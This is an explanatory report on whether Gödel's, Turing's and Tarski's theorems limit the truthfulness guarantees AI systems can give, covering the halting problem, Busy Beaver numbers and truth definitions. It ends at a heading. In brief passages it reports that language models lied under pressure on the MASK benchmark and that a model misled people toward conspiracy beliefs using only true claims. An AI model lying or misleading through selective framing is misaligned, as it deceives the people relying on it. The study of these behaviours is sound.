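# Do undecidability results limit the truthfulness guarantees AI systems can give?

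## What would a truthfulness guarantee promise?

An undecidability result proves that no single mechanical method can answer every question in some family of yes-or-no questions. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no list of true axioms that a machine could write out settles every question about the whole numbers. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop running. Alfred Tarski proved a related theorem about defining truth, and Henry Rice proved one about checking what programs compute.

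Language models, the programs behind chatbots, write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Some of this text is false or unsupported, which researchers call hallucination. Engineers, business professors and security companies have used theorems by Gödel and Turing to explain why hallucination will never go away, and people often cite these theorems as proof that nobody can guarantee a truthful AI system. What such a proof would rule out depends on what the guarantee promises.

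### Truthfulness and honesty

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes truthful AI systems from honest ones, though the two words mean much the same in everyday speech. A truthful system states only what is true, while an honest system states only what it believes. The paper calls a system "undeluded" if it believes only true things. A system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true.

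An honest speaker can still say something false. In an example from Evans and colleagues, a company's spokesperson tells the public something she believes but other staff know to be false. If training rewards an AI system both for honesty and for stating some useful falsehood, the system can collect both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. Evans and colleagues prefer to aim for truthfulness partly for this reason, and partly because an inspector can compare a statement with the world without first working out what it means for a machine to believe something.

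The two properties also diverge in measurements. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested a range of language models for honesty separately from accuracy, meaning the correctness of a model's beliefs. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Most of the leading models of the time scored well on existing truthfulness tests but showed a substantial tendency to lie under pressure.

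True statements can mislead, too. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model argued either for or against conspiracy theories while restricted to true claims. When the model argued for a theory, people's belief in it still rose by 4.55 points on average, only about a third of the effect in earlier experiments without the restriction. Arguing against a theory lowered belief by 10.98 points. The model could raise belief by stressing suggestive facts, leaving out context or placing true claims side by side so that they implied a false conclusion.

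Evans and colleagues use "broad truthfulness" for a standard that would also forbid this and would require a system to be clear and open about the limits of its knowledge. Their narrow standard forbids only false statements. Gödel's and Turing's theorems concern the truth of individual sentences, so the narrow standard is the one they could undermine. From here on, this report uses "truthfulness" in the narrow sense.

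### Four promises in one phrase

Imagine a company that sells an assistant as "guaranteed truthful". Its customers could reasonably expect any of four things:

1. The assistant answers every question correctly.
2. The assistant never asserts a falsehood, though it may abstain, that is, reply "I don't know".
3. Outsiders such as auditors or regulators can examine the assistant and certify that it is truthful.
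4. The assistant can vouch for itself, by establishing that what it asserts is true.

An assistant that answers everything correctly never asserts a falsehood, but one that never asserts a falsehood may leave questions unanswered. Evans and colleagues point out that a system that makes no statements is trivially truthful. Such a system would be useless, so they want developers to increase both the probability that what a system states is true and the probability that it would state any given truth if asked about it. Logicians call a system sound if it never gives a false answer, and complete if it answers every question in its domain. Never asserting a falsehood requires only soundness, while answering every question correctly also requires completeness.

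Certification concerns what people can know about a system, and a system might be perfectly sound without anyone being able to show it. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) separates the assumption that a system is sound, which it calls accuracy, from the assumption that people can know this, which it calls trust. Trust matters most to many buyers. In the University of Cambridge's *Mathematical paradox demonstrates the limits of AI*, the mathematician Matthew Colbrook places the problem in uses that require a guarantee, since outsiders often cannot tell how an AI system reaches its answers. Evans and colleagues propose certification bodies to assess systems and adjudicators to rule on challenged statements.

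Self-certification is harder to make sense of, because any program, even a faulty one, can print "everything I print is true". The sentence is evidence of truthfulness only if it results from reasoning or checking that would have turned out differently had the system been unsound. Logicians use the term "reflection principle" for this kind of statement, in which a system affirms that whatever it proves is true.

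All four promises are easy to keep for a simple enough device, but harder for one with a larger domain. For example, a gadget could store the hundred products of one-digit numbers, from 0 × 0 to 9 × 9, and look up the answer when someone enters two digits. It would answer every question in its domain and, if the stored table is right, never give a false answer. An auditor could check all hundred entries in an afternoon, and the gadget could include a routine that recomputes each product by repeated addition and reports any mismatch.

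### What a guarantee has to fix

A guarantee is a claim about a system's answers that holds under stated assumptions, with a stated tolerance for error. "This system is truthful" omits both the assumptions and the tolerance.

A truthfulness guarantee has to specify which questions it covers. Evans and colleagues expect standards to differ by domain, and note that users may want one standard for AI that gives legal information and another for AI that recommends television shows. The domain matters even more in mathematics. "Products of one-digit numbers" and "all sentences about whole numbers" are both well-defined domains, but only the first has few enough questions to list in a table with their answers.

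A truthfulness guarantee also has to specify how much error is acceptable. Evans and colleagues consider perfect truthfulness impossible in practice, and propose instead that systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that a contemporary AI system should have been able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false. What counts as negligent would depend on the context and change as AI improves. They add that a statement more likely true than not could still be unacceptable if the system made it with too much confidence.

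Some errors come from missing information, not from a limit of logic. A Binghamton University professor, in a Conversation article republished by Stuff, describes an attempt to predict which of more than half a million Mexican university students would finish their degrees on time. The best algorithms were right about 80% of the time. Many students had identical grades, ages and other recorded features, yet some finished on time and others did not. No method that uses only those records can predict both groups correctly, however long it runs.

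A guarantee also depends on how much time and memory the system is allowed. Trying every possible divisor will eventually find the factors of any whole number, but for some 300-digit numbers this would take far longer than the age of the universe. A guarantee that a system will eventually answer correctly may therefore be true but useless. Limits can also make a question easier. Turing showed that no program can always determine whether a given program will ever stop, but anyone can find out whether it stops within a million steps by running it for a million steps.

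Finally, a system's error rate depends on how the questions are chosen. Suppose a system errs on ten of a thousand typical questions. A user who picks among the thousand at random faces an error rate of 1%, but an opponent who has found the ten can ask only those and raise it to 100%. Computer scientists call a guarantee about randomly chosen questions average-case, and one that holds for any choice of question worst-case.

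### Programs and decidable questions

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow without judgment. To prove things about all possible programs, Turing needed a machine simple enough to describe exactly. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite set of states. At each step, a fixed rule uses the current symbol and state to determine what to write, where to move and which state comes next.

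A very small Turing machine can check whether a row of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. It has two working states, "even" and "odd", and starts in "even". The head moves right, switching state when it reads a 1 and keeping its state when it reads a 0. The machine stops at the first blank cell and answers yes if the state is "even". On the row 1 0 1, its states after each step are "odd", "odd" and "even", so it answers yes.

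With enough tape and time, a Turing machine can carry out any computation that a modern computer can, including running a language model. Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) rely on this in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* when they represent language models as Turing machines.

A class of questions is decidable if a single program can take any question in the class and always stop with the right answer. For example, whether a row contains as many 0s as 1s is decidable, because a program can count both. Any single yes-or-no question is trivially decidable, because either the program that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" is right, even if nobody knows which.

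Often only a weaker property is available. A set is computably enumerable if some program can list its members, although there may be no way to confirm that something is not a member. Consider the whole numbers that are sums of three cubes, with negative numbers allowed. A program can try all triples in order of size and print each sum. For decades nobody knew whether 42 would appear. In 2019 Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found three 17-digit numbers, two positive and one negative, whose cubes add up to it. If 42 had not belonged to the set, the search alone would never have shown that. A different method, using remainders on division by 9, shows that 4 is not a sum of three cubes. For some computably enumerable sets, no method covers all the non-members.

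### Theories and proofs

A formal theory consists of axioms and exact rules for deriving further sentences from them. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls that about a century ago David Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of statements in which each statement is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier ones, A and "if A, then B". Checking a proof is mechanical, so a program can write out every possible sequence of statements, check each one and print the last line of those that pass. The provable sentences of a formal theory therefore form a computably enumerable set.

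Peano arithmetic is the standard theory of the whole numbers from zero up. It starts from 0 and an operation S that gives a number's successor, the next number, so 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0. Under its axioms, 0 is not the successor of any number, and different numbers have different successors. Two more axioms, x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y), define addition, and a similar pair defines multiplication. The theory also includes induction, the principle that if a property holds for 0, and passes from each number to the next, then it holds for every number. The proof that 1 + 1 = 2 takes two steps: S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0) = SS0.

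"Sound" and "complete" apply to theories as well as to systems that answer questions. A theory is sound if it proves only true sentences, and complete if it proves or refutes every sentence in its language. A sentence that a theory can neither prove nor refute is independent of that theory.

Peano arithmetic without induction gives a simple example of an independent sentence. It still proves each case of 0 + x = x, such as 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 2 = 2, but it does not prove the general sentence "0 + x = x for every x". It cannot refute that sentence either, because the sentence is true and the remaining axioms are sound. Restoring induction makes the sentence provable. Gödel's theorem addresses whether adding enough good axioms could close every such gap.

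### A diagonal argument in a small table

Many undecidability proofs use the same trick, which goes back to Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets. We can start by writing down how three programs, A, B and C, each answer the same three yes-or-no questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | **yes** | no | no |
| Program B | yes | **yes** | no |
| Program C | no | no | **no** |

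The answers on the diagonal, in bold, are yes, yes, no. Reversing each one gives no, no, yes. This new row differs from A's answers on question 1, from B's on question 2 and from C's on question 3. The reversed diagonal of any such table differs from every row in at least one place. If the correct answers are no, no, yes, each of the three programs makes a mistake.

With three programs, one can fix the problem by writing a fourth that answers no, no, yes. The argument then needs a fourth question, and the reversed diagonal of the larger table differs from all four rows. An infinite table can include every program that answers all the questions, because programs are finite texts and can be listed first, second, third and so on. Each of these programs gets a row, and each question gets a column. The reversed diagonal again differs from every row, but no program can be added to match it because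 the table already includes every program that answers all the questions.

So far the reversed diagonal is only a string of yeses and noes, and it is a problem only if those are the correct answers to questions somebody could ask. Turing supplied such questions by asking about the behavior of the programs themselves. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) applies the same kind of argument to language models and concludes that every model on such a list must hallucinate on some inputs.

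### Three claims that AI must err

José Parra Moyano, a professor at the business school IMD, gives the popular form of the argument in *LLMs will hallucinate forever* (2025). He compares a model's training data to a company rulebook that cannot cover every situation. A model that answers anyway has to make something up, he argues, so hallucination is "a Gödelian inevitability". But he makes an exception for a system that says "I don't know", which he describes as consistent but incomplete. He reports that the rate of such replies rose from about 1% in OpenAI's earlier models to over 50% in GPT-5. His claim is therefore about the promise to answer every question correctly.

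Banerjee and colleagues go further, arguing that no improvement in design, data or fact-checking can remove hallucinations entirely. They call hallucinations "not just occasional errors but an inevitable feature of these systems", and cite Gödel's first theorem and the undecidability of the halting problem, the question of whether a program will stop. If they are right, both the promise never to assert a falsehood and the promise to answer everything would fail. However, their definition of hallucination also includes output inconsistent with the training data, which need not be false. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of hallucination research, also appeals to Gödel and Turing. It concludes that no model can perfectly classify the intent behind every query, or always separate what is correct from what is incorrect or uncertain.

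The security company Pentera says people want a model that can audit itself, prove its own consistency and report when it is wrong. In Pentera's account, this amounts to wanting a system that contains its own truth predicate, a formula that picks out exactly the true sentences of the system's own language. Pentera calls this "mathematically impossible in the strong sense, not merely difficult".

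## Can any machine answer every question correctly?

An assistant that answered every question correctly could tell programmers whether their programs will ever stop. This would be useful because, from the outside, a program stuck in an endless loop looks the same as one that needs another hour. Turing proved that no program can predict this for all programs. His result also gives a shorter proof of Gödel's theorem about arithmetic than the one Gödel published five years earlier.

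### Predicting whether a program will stop

It is easy to tell whether some programs will stop. A program that prints "hello" and ends will stop, and one that counts upward with no instruction to end will not. For other programs, the question is as hard as a famous problem in mathematics. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first number that is not such a sum. Proving whether this program stops would settle the conjecture. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) mentions a Turing machine that carries out this search with only 25 states.

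Suppose, though, that somebody has written a program called Predictor that handles every case. Predictor takes the text of a program and an input for it, always finishes, and correctly answers "stops" or "runs forever". A program's text is an ordinary string of characters, so a program can receive its own text as input, just as a word counter can count the words in its own code. With Predictor as a component, we could write another program, Contrary:

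1. Contrary receives the text of some program P.
2. It runs Predictor to find out whether P stops when given P's own text.
3. If Predictor answers "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If Predictor answers "runs forever", Contrary stops.

When Contrary is given its own text, it loops forever if Predictor outputs "stops" and stops if Predictor outputs "runs forever". Predictor is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. This is a diagonal argument. In a table whose rows are programs and whose columns are their texts, Contrary differs from every program at the entry on the diagonal, where that program runs on its own text.

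The proof is short enough to teach in a lecture, and computers can check it. Dudenhefner's *Mechanizing Undecidable Properties of Rewriting Systems using the Rocq Prover* (2026) uses Rocq, a program that verifies proofs step by step, to treat the theorem for Turing machines with one tape and two symbols.

The argument applies whatever Predictor's speed, size or inner workings. It assumes that Predictor is a program, accepts every program with every input, always answers, and is never wrong. It also assumes that the programs Predictor examines can use unlimited memory, which no physical computer has. The result still holds if Predictor only has to predict whether programs that take no input will stop, because a programmer can write any input into the program's text.

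### From programs to arithmetic

Questions about programs are also questions about whole numbers. One number can encode a snapshot of a Turing machine (its tape contents, head position and current state), and another can encode a sequence of snapshots. The statement "program P stops" then becomes "there is a number that encodes a run of P ending in a stop". Gödel found a way to write such sentences using only addition, multiplication and the usual logical words.

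Suppose a formal theory can express these sentences, is sound and complete, and has axioms that a program can list. We could then predict whether any program P stops by generating the theory's proofs one after another until one ended in either "P stops" or "P never stops". Completeness ensures that one of the two sentences eventually turns up, and soundness ensures that it is true. But this procedure would be Predictor, which cannot exist. Therefore, if a theory that can express these sentences is sound and has axioms a program can list, it must leave some sentence of arithmetic unsettled, which is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

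Gödel's own proof assumed less than soundness. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser reduced the assumption to consistency, meaning that the theory never proves both a sentence and its negation. Rosser's version also needs the theory to prove some elementary facts about addition and multiplication, which Peano arithmetic does.

None of the main assumptions is idle, as we can see by dropping them one at a time:

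| Theorem | Assumption | What becomes possible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Turing | The predictor covers all programs | A predictor for one particular program can simply print the right answer. |
| Turing | The predictor always answers | It can run the program and report "stops" if that happens. It is never wrong, but stays silent about programs that run forever. |
| Turing | The predictor is never wrong | It can print "stops" every time. |
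| Gödel | A program can list the axioms | Every true sentence of arithmetic can serve as an axiom. The theory is sound and complete, but no program can list its axioms. |
| Gödel | The theory is consistent | From a contradiction the theory proves every sentence, including the false ones. |
| Gödel | The theory covers both addition and multiplication | A complete theory exists for whole numbers with addition alone. |

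### The promise that fails

Therefore, no machine can correctly answer every question about the behavior of programs or about the arithmetic of whole numbers. A machine that could answer every question in arithmetic could also determine whether any given program stops, because that question can be translated into arithmetic.

More data or a larger model does not change this conclusion. Adding a second model to check the first does not change it either, because two programs working together are equivalent to one program. The conclusion also holds when a language model chooses its words partly at random, as is usual. If such a model were certain to be right whatever its random choices, it would still be right with those choices fixed in advance, and it would then be an ordinary program.

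The theorems do not determine how a machine fails. When it cannot answer a question correctly, it may give a false answer, reply "I don't know" or never finish. The difference matters to a customer who needs a truthful assistant.

### A machine that never errs

A simple machine, which we can call Searcher, fails only in the harmless way. Given a sentence of arithmetic, it goes through the possible proofs in Peano arithmetic, shortest first. It answers "yes" if it finds a proof of the sentence, "no" if it finds a proof of the negation, and "I don't know" if it runs out of time before finding either.

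Searcher never gives a false answer if Peano arithmetic is sound, which hardly any mathematician doubts. It always finishes, and it answers infinitely many questions if its time limit grows fast enough with the length of the question. For example, it can confirm or refute every claim of the form "a + b = c" for particular numbers. Given more time, it also finds proofs of general theorems, such as that there is no largest prime.

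Trying proofs in order of length is impractically slow, but candidate proofs could instead come from a person, a language model or a lucky guess. As long as a correct checker tests each candidate before Searcher answers, a bad suggestion wastes time but never produces a false answer.

Gödel's and Turing's theorems are therefore compatible with a promise never to assert a falsehood. Parra Moyano is right to make an exception for systems that say "I don't know." Banerjee and colleagues argue that no change in design can eliminate hallucination, but these two theorems alone don't establish that.

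### A gap that moves

Searcher's safety means that it misses some truths, and we can write one of them down. The security site defuse.ca has a proof of Gödel's second theorem, which concerns whether a theory can prove its own consistency. The program used in that proof also gives a concrete case of the first theorem.

The program, M, receives the text of a program X and goes through all proofs in Peano arithmetic. If it finds a proof that X never stops when given its own text, M stops. Otherwise it keeps searching. When M is given its own text, it searches for a proof of the sentence "M, given its own text, never stops". If there were such a proof, M would find it and stop, and Peano arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. Since Peano arithmetic is sound, there is no such proof. M therefore searches forever, which makes the sentence true, but Searcher can never confirm it.

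Writing M requires only a program that checks proofs in the theory, so another program could write M automatically for any theory we choose.

The trick also works on an assistant that does not use formal proofs. For any assistant that never errs about programs, we can write a program that asks the assistant whether the program itself will run forever. The program stops if the assistant answers "yes, forever", and otherwise runs forever. Both "yes, forever" and "no, it stops" would therefore be false, so an assistant that never errs must leave the question unanswered. The program then runs forever, and the assistant has failed to say so.

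Adding the missing sentence as an axiom settles only the question about M. Peano arithmetic with the axiom "M, given its own text, never stops" is still sound, since the axiom is true, and a Searcher that uses this larger theory answers that question at once. But the larger theory has more proofs, so a different program, M₁, searches them, and the larger theory cannot prove that M₁ never stops when given its own text. Adding that sentence as an axiom creates the same problem for M₂, then M₃, and so on.

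We could try to add the whole infinite series at once. A program can generate the sentences one after another, so it can also list the axioms of the theory that contains them all. Gödel's theorem therefore applies to that theory too, and we can write a new search program for it. No computable way of adding axioms, however long it goes on, produces a sound theory with nothing left to add.

Adding a sentence also requires a reason to believe it. We accepted the sentence about M because we accepted that Peano arithmetic is sound. An assistant that added sentences without a good reason would soon add a false one and lose the guarantee that it never errs.

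### No single question defeats every machine

Every student in a class may get some exam question wrong, although every question has at least one student who got it right. Popular accounts of undecidability often miss the corresponding distinction for machines. Turing's and Gödel's theorems support this statement:

*For every machine that never errs, there is a question it fails to answer.*

They do not support this one:

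*There is a question that every machine that never errs fails to answer.*

The second statement is false, because any single yes-or-no question is decidable. A program that prints the right answer to that question, and "I don't know" to everything else, answers the question and never errs. This holds even if the question is about the programs themselves, since the question about M has a fixed correct answer that a program can print.

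We may not know the right answer, and a program that happens to print it gives users no reason to trust it. But that lack of a reason depends on what people know at a given time, and it may change. The theorems do not identify any question about whole numbers that can never be answered. Similarly, any true sentence is provable in some sound theory, if only one that takes the sentence itself as an axiom, so a sentence is independent only relative to a particular theory.

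Some technical papers, like some popular ones, wrongly infer that a question about one system is undecidable because no procedure can answer it for every system. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) starts from the correct result that no single procedure can decide for every program whether its behavior has some desired property, then infers that "evaluating any non-trivial alignment property of a Turing-complete AGI is undecidable". If "a Turing-complete AGI" means one particular system, whether it has the property is a single yes-or-no question, and a single question is never undecidable. Gumbau Mezquita grants that people may be able to verify one fixed system at one moment, and puts more weight on systems that rewrite themselves. The impossibility applies to a procedure meant to cover every program that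 such a system might become.

### Busy Beaver numbers

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced a game that illustrates both the general impossibility and the individual answers. It uses all Turing machines with n working states and two symbols, 0 and 1, each started on a tape filled with 0s. Some stop and others run forever. The Busy Beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any machine that stops. There are only finitely many machines with n states, so each S(n) is a definite whole number.

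No program can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, we could find out whether any machine with n states stops by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that will never stop. But each value is just a number, and people have found several: S(1) = 1, S(2) = 6, S(3) = 21 and S(4) = 107.

The method, as Quanta Magazine (2025) describes it, is to list the machines, simulate them, discard those that show signs of never stopping, and time the rest. The hard part is proving that the discarded machines run forever. In 1963 Radó called the situation for S(4) "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a proof of its value twenty years later. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove that S(5) = 47,176,870.

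Blanchard and colleagues proved it in an online collaboration that drew in hundreds of people, many without an academic post. There are more than 16 trillion machines with five states, but the collaboration cut the list to 181,385,789 by removing redundant ones. No program can predict whether every machine stops, so members wrote many programs that each work for a large family of machines. Most of these show that a machine runs forever by finding a set of tape patterns that includes every pattern the machine reaches and none at which it stops, and that the machine cannot leave.

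All the partial predictors failed on thirteen machines, so members of the collaboration wrote a separate proof for each. One of these machines, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a repeating pattern, which simulation alone would never have revealed. The collaboration checked the whole proof in the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a newsletter of the same community, Marcelo Fornet used Anthropic's model Claude in July 2026 to translate nearly all of it into Lean, another proof assistant. Translations of the proofs for the last two machines followed within eleven days.

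In 2020 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectured the correct value of S(5), but only because nobody had found a machine that ran longer before halting in 30 years. A system meant never to assert a falsehood would have had good reason to abstain then, but can give the value now.

### Six states and beyond

For six states, S(6) is larger than a tower of 2s, each the exponent of the one below, whose height is the value of another such tower with 65,536 twos. The proof is not finished, and BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* counted 608 unsettled machines on October 30, 2026, treating equivalent machines as one. AI systems have contributed much more to this work than they did to S(5), especially on the last thousand or so machines.

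Antihydra is one of the unsettled machines. In effect, it starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It stops if the odd numbers in the sequence ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they seem to, the machine will almost certainly never stop. Nobody has proved that it runs forever, and contributors to BusyBeaverWiki describe it as "probviously" non-halting, from "probably" and "obviously". An assistant could truthfully report that there are strong statistical reasons to think Antihydra runs forever, but stating flatly that it does would claim more than anyone has proved.

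A clever proof may yet settle whether Antihydra halts. For some larger machines, we know that the usual axioms are not enough to settle the question. Mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics from a theory of sets called ZF, named after Ernst Zermelo and Abraham Fraenkel. ZFC adds the axiom of choice, which doesn't change which Turing machines the theory can prove to run forever.

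Michel (2009) explains in *The Busy Beaver Competition* why ZF, like Peano arithmetic, cannot prove the values of the Busy Beaver numbers from some point on. For each theory, there is a machine that runs forever but that the theory cannot prove runs forever. If that machine has N states, proving the value of S(N) would require proving that the machine never stops, which the theory cannot do. The argument does not establish how large N is.

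To find out, people have built explicit machines and tried to make them small. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, gave the first, with 7,910 states. Its independence relied on a result by the logician Harvey Friedman for which no proof had appeared. Later machines use a more direct design. They go through all proofs in ZF, or in a theory that is consistent exactly when ZF is, and stop if they find a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, such a machine runs forever, but ZF cannot prove this, because by Gödel's second theorem a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

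By August 2025 the record was 432 states. In October 2026 it fell four times in eleven days, to 335, 254, 230 and 215, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*. ChatGPT helped find the machines with 254 and 230 states, and Claude helped put the proofs for the last three into Rocq. Part of the reduction came from choosing a smaller theory to search. The theory used for the 230-state machine appears to need only one pattern of axioms, according to a Mastodon post by the pseudonymous theHigherGeometer (2026). In November theHigherGeometer (2026) reported a 192-state machine in another post, but it tests a different set theory, New Foundations, so the record for ZF remains 215.

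The first Busy Beaver number that ZF cannot determine is therefore somewhere from S(6) to S(215). Aaronson had conjectured that it comes no later than S(20). After the huge new lower bounds for S(6) in 2025, he wondered in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* whether it might come as early as S(7), S(8) or S(9), and a commenter asked why it couldn't be S(6).

A truthful assistant that asserts only what ZF proves must decline to answer yes or no when asked whether the 215-state machine ever stops. If its designers also let it assume that ZF is consistent, it can answer "no, it runs forever", but its guarantee then depends on that assumption too. With or without the assumption, the assistant can give a more useful answer than "I don't know" by saying that the machine runs forever if ZF is consistent and stops if it is not. That answer can be proved without assuming that ZF is consistent.

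## Does the undefinability of truth stop a machine from telling the truth?

In 1933 the Polish logician Alfred Tarski published a theorem that concerns only defining truth for a language within that same language. It does not prevent a machine from stating true sentences and no false ones. People often shorten the theorem to "truth cannot be defined". Without qualification, that would make a promise of truthfulness meaningless, because nobody could explain what the assistant was promising.

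### What the theorem states

A formula of arithmetic can define a set of numbers. For example, "there is a y such that y + y = x" holds exactly when x is even, so it defines the set of even numbers. If we give every sentence a code number, formulas can also define sets of sentences. For example, one formula holds for exactly the codes of sentences provable in Peano arithmetic.

Tarski's theorem is that no formula does the same for truth:

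*There is no formula True(x) of arithmetic such that, for every sentence A of arithmetic, True(x) holds for the code of A exactly when A is true.*

The condition on True(x) is an instance of what Tarski called Convention T, which requires a definition of truth to imply an equivalence of this kind for every sentence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*. An example in English is "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white".

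### The liar sentence

The proof is based on an ancient paradox. "This sentence is false" seems to be false if it is true, and true if it is false. Arithmetic has no word for "this", but a result called the diagonal lemma provides a substitute. For any formula F(x), the lemma gives a sentence G that is true exactly when F(x) holds for G's own code. We can construct G in three steps:

1. Let d(n) be the code of the sentence we get by putting the number n into the formula whose code is n. A program can compute d, so arithmetic can express it.
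2. Take the formula F(d(x)) and call its code k.
3. Put k into that formula. The result, F(d(k)), is G.

By the definition of d, d(k) is the code of the sentence we get by putting k into the formula with code k. That sentence is G, so G is true exactly when F(x) holds for G's code.

If True(x) exists, applying the lemma to "not True(x)" gives a sentence L, the liar, that is true exactly when True(x) does not hold for L's code. But True(x) holds for L's code exactly when L is true. Therefore L is true exactly when it is not true, which is impossible, so True(x) does not exist.

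We cannot avoid the problem by banning sentences that refer to themselves. Kripke (1975) points out in *Outline of a Theory of Truth* that Gödel's method makes such sentences as legitimate as arithmetic, because they contain only arithmetic.

*Varieties of truth definitions* (Gruza and Łełyk, 2023) states a version of the undefinability theorem in terms of what a theory can prove. No consistent theory with enough arithmetic has a formula True(x) for which it proves "True(code of A) if and only if A" for every sentence A in its own language. If a theory had such a formula, it would prove, for some sentence L, both that L is equivalent to True(code of L) and that L is equivalent to the negation of True(code of L).

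### Beyond every computable list

Tarski's theorem shows that no formula of arithmetic, however long, describes all and only the true sentences of arithmetic. This is stronger than Gödel's result that no program can list them, because arithmetic can describe some sets that no program can list. For example, no program can list all the programs that run forever, but the formula "no number encodes a run of program x ending in a stop" describes them.

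The theorem therefore gives another proof that a sound theory whose axioms a program can list cannot prove every true sentence. Arithmetic can define the set of sentences that the theory proves but cannot define the set of true sentences, so the two sets differ. Since the theory proves only true sentences, there must be a true sentence it does not prove.

Tarski's theorem also applies to some processes more powerful than any program that must give a final answer. For example, a process might label sentences "true" or "false" and revise each label finitely many times, without ever marking a label as final. Such a process can eventually label every statement of the form "program P stops" correctly by starting with "false", running P, and switching to "true" if P stops. But no such process can eventually label every sentence of arithmetic correctly. If one did, the formula "from some step on,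 the label of sentence x is always 'true'" would define truth in arithmetic.

The same reasoning applies to any labeling process that arithmetic can describe, including an AI system whose training never ends. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) also uses this reasoning to show that arithmetic cannot define an assignment of probabilities that gives every arithmetical truth a 1.

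### Defining truth in a richer language

Tarski's 1933 paper also gave four examples of successful definitions of truth. His general method defines truth for one language in a stronger language, called the metalanguage. For arithmetic, the definition starts with equations such as 2 + 2 = 4, which are true if both sides have the same value. "A and B" is true if A and B are both true, "not A" is true if A is not, and "there is a y such that A(y)" is true if A(y) is true for at least one number y.

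Exactly one set of sentences obeys all these rules, and set theory can define truth in arithmetic as membership in that set. This definition can't be stated in arithmetic, because variables in arithmetic stand for single numbers, not infinite sets. Set theory likewise can't define truth for its own sentences, which requires a still stronger language. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that mathematicians usually give that definition informally, in English.

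Another option is to add a symbol for truth to arithmetic and adopt the rules as axioms, as in one of the theories that Gruza and Łełyk study. The symbol then applies to the original sentences of arithmetic, which do not contain it.

A company can therefore use set theory to define exactly what it means for an assistant to assert only true sentences of arithmetic. That definition does not give the assistant a way to find out which sentences are true. For example, set theory can define what it means for "the 215-state machine never stops" to be true, but ZF, if consistent, cannot prove that sentence.

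### Truth for simpler sentences

Arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences up to any fixed level of complexity. Gruza and Łełyk describe a series of formulas, Tr₀, Tr₁, Tr₂ and so on. Each Trₙ is correct for sentences of depth n or less. Depth is the number of layers of "not", "and" and "there is" in a sentence. This covers "for every" too, because "every number is A" means "there is no number that is not A".

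Tr₀ accepts an equation between particular numbers if both sides have the same value. Each later formula accepts whatever the one before it accepts at lower depths, and applies these rules to sentences of depth n:

- Trₙ accepts "not A" if Trₙ₋₁ does not accept A.
- Trₙ accepts "A and B" if Trₙ₋₁ accepts both A and B.
- Trₙ accepts "there is a y such that A(y)" if there is a number for which Trₙ₋₁ accepts the resulting sentence.

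The sentence "there is no y such that y + y = 7", which means that 7 is odd, is an example. It has depth 2, because it puts a "not" in front of a "there is". Tr₂ accepts it if Tr₁ does not accept "there is a y such that y + y = 7". Tr₁ would accept that only if Tr₀ accepted one of the equations 0 + 0 = 7, 1 + 1 = 7, 2 + 2 = 7 and so on. The left-hand sides are 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, never 7, so Tr₀ accepts none of the equations. Tr₁ therefore does not accept the sentence without the "not", and Tr₂ correctly accepts the original.

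We can still use the diagonal lemma to write a liar sentence for Tr₂, which is true exactly when Tr₂ does not accept it. If this sentence had depth 2 or less, Tr₂ would have to classify it correctly, and Tarski's contradiction would return. The sentence must therefore be deeper than 2. Tr₂ accepts nothing that deep, so the sentence is true, and a later formula in the series accepts it. This is not a paradox, because Tr₂ only has to be correct for sentences of depth 2 or less.

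Every sentence has a finite depth, so some formula in the series correctly classifies it as true or false. Tarski's theorem shows only that no single formula does this for every sentence.

Logicians more often measure a sentence's complexity by how many times it switches between "for every" and "there is", not counting phrases that cover only numbers up to a given limit. Goldbach's conjecture needs only one "for every", because a program can check each even number. The twin prime conjecture, that for every number there is a larger prime p such that p + 2 is also prime, has one switch. Mercier and colleagues note that for any fixed number of switches, Peano arithmetic can define truth for sentences with at most that many.

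These formulas are definitions, not programs. Checking whether Tr₁ is true of a sentence can require searching through the numbers for one that meets a condition, and the search never ends if no number does.

### Kripke's truth predicate

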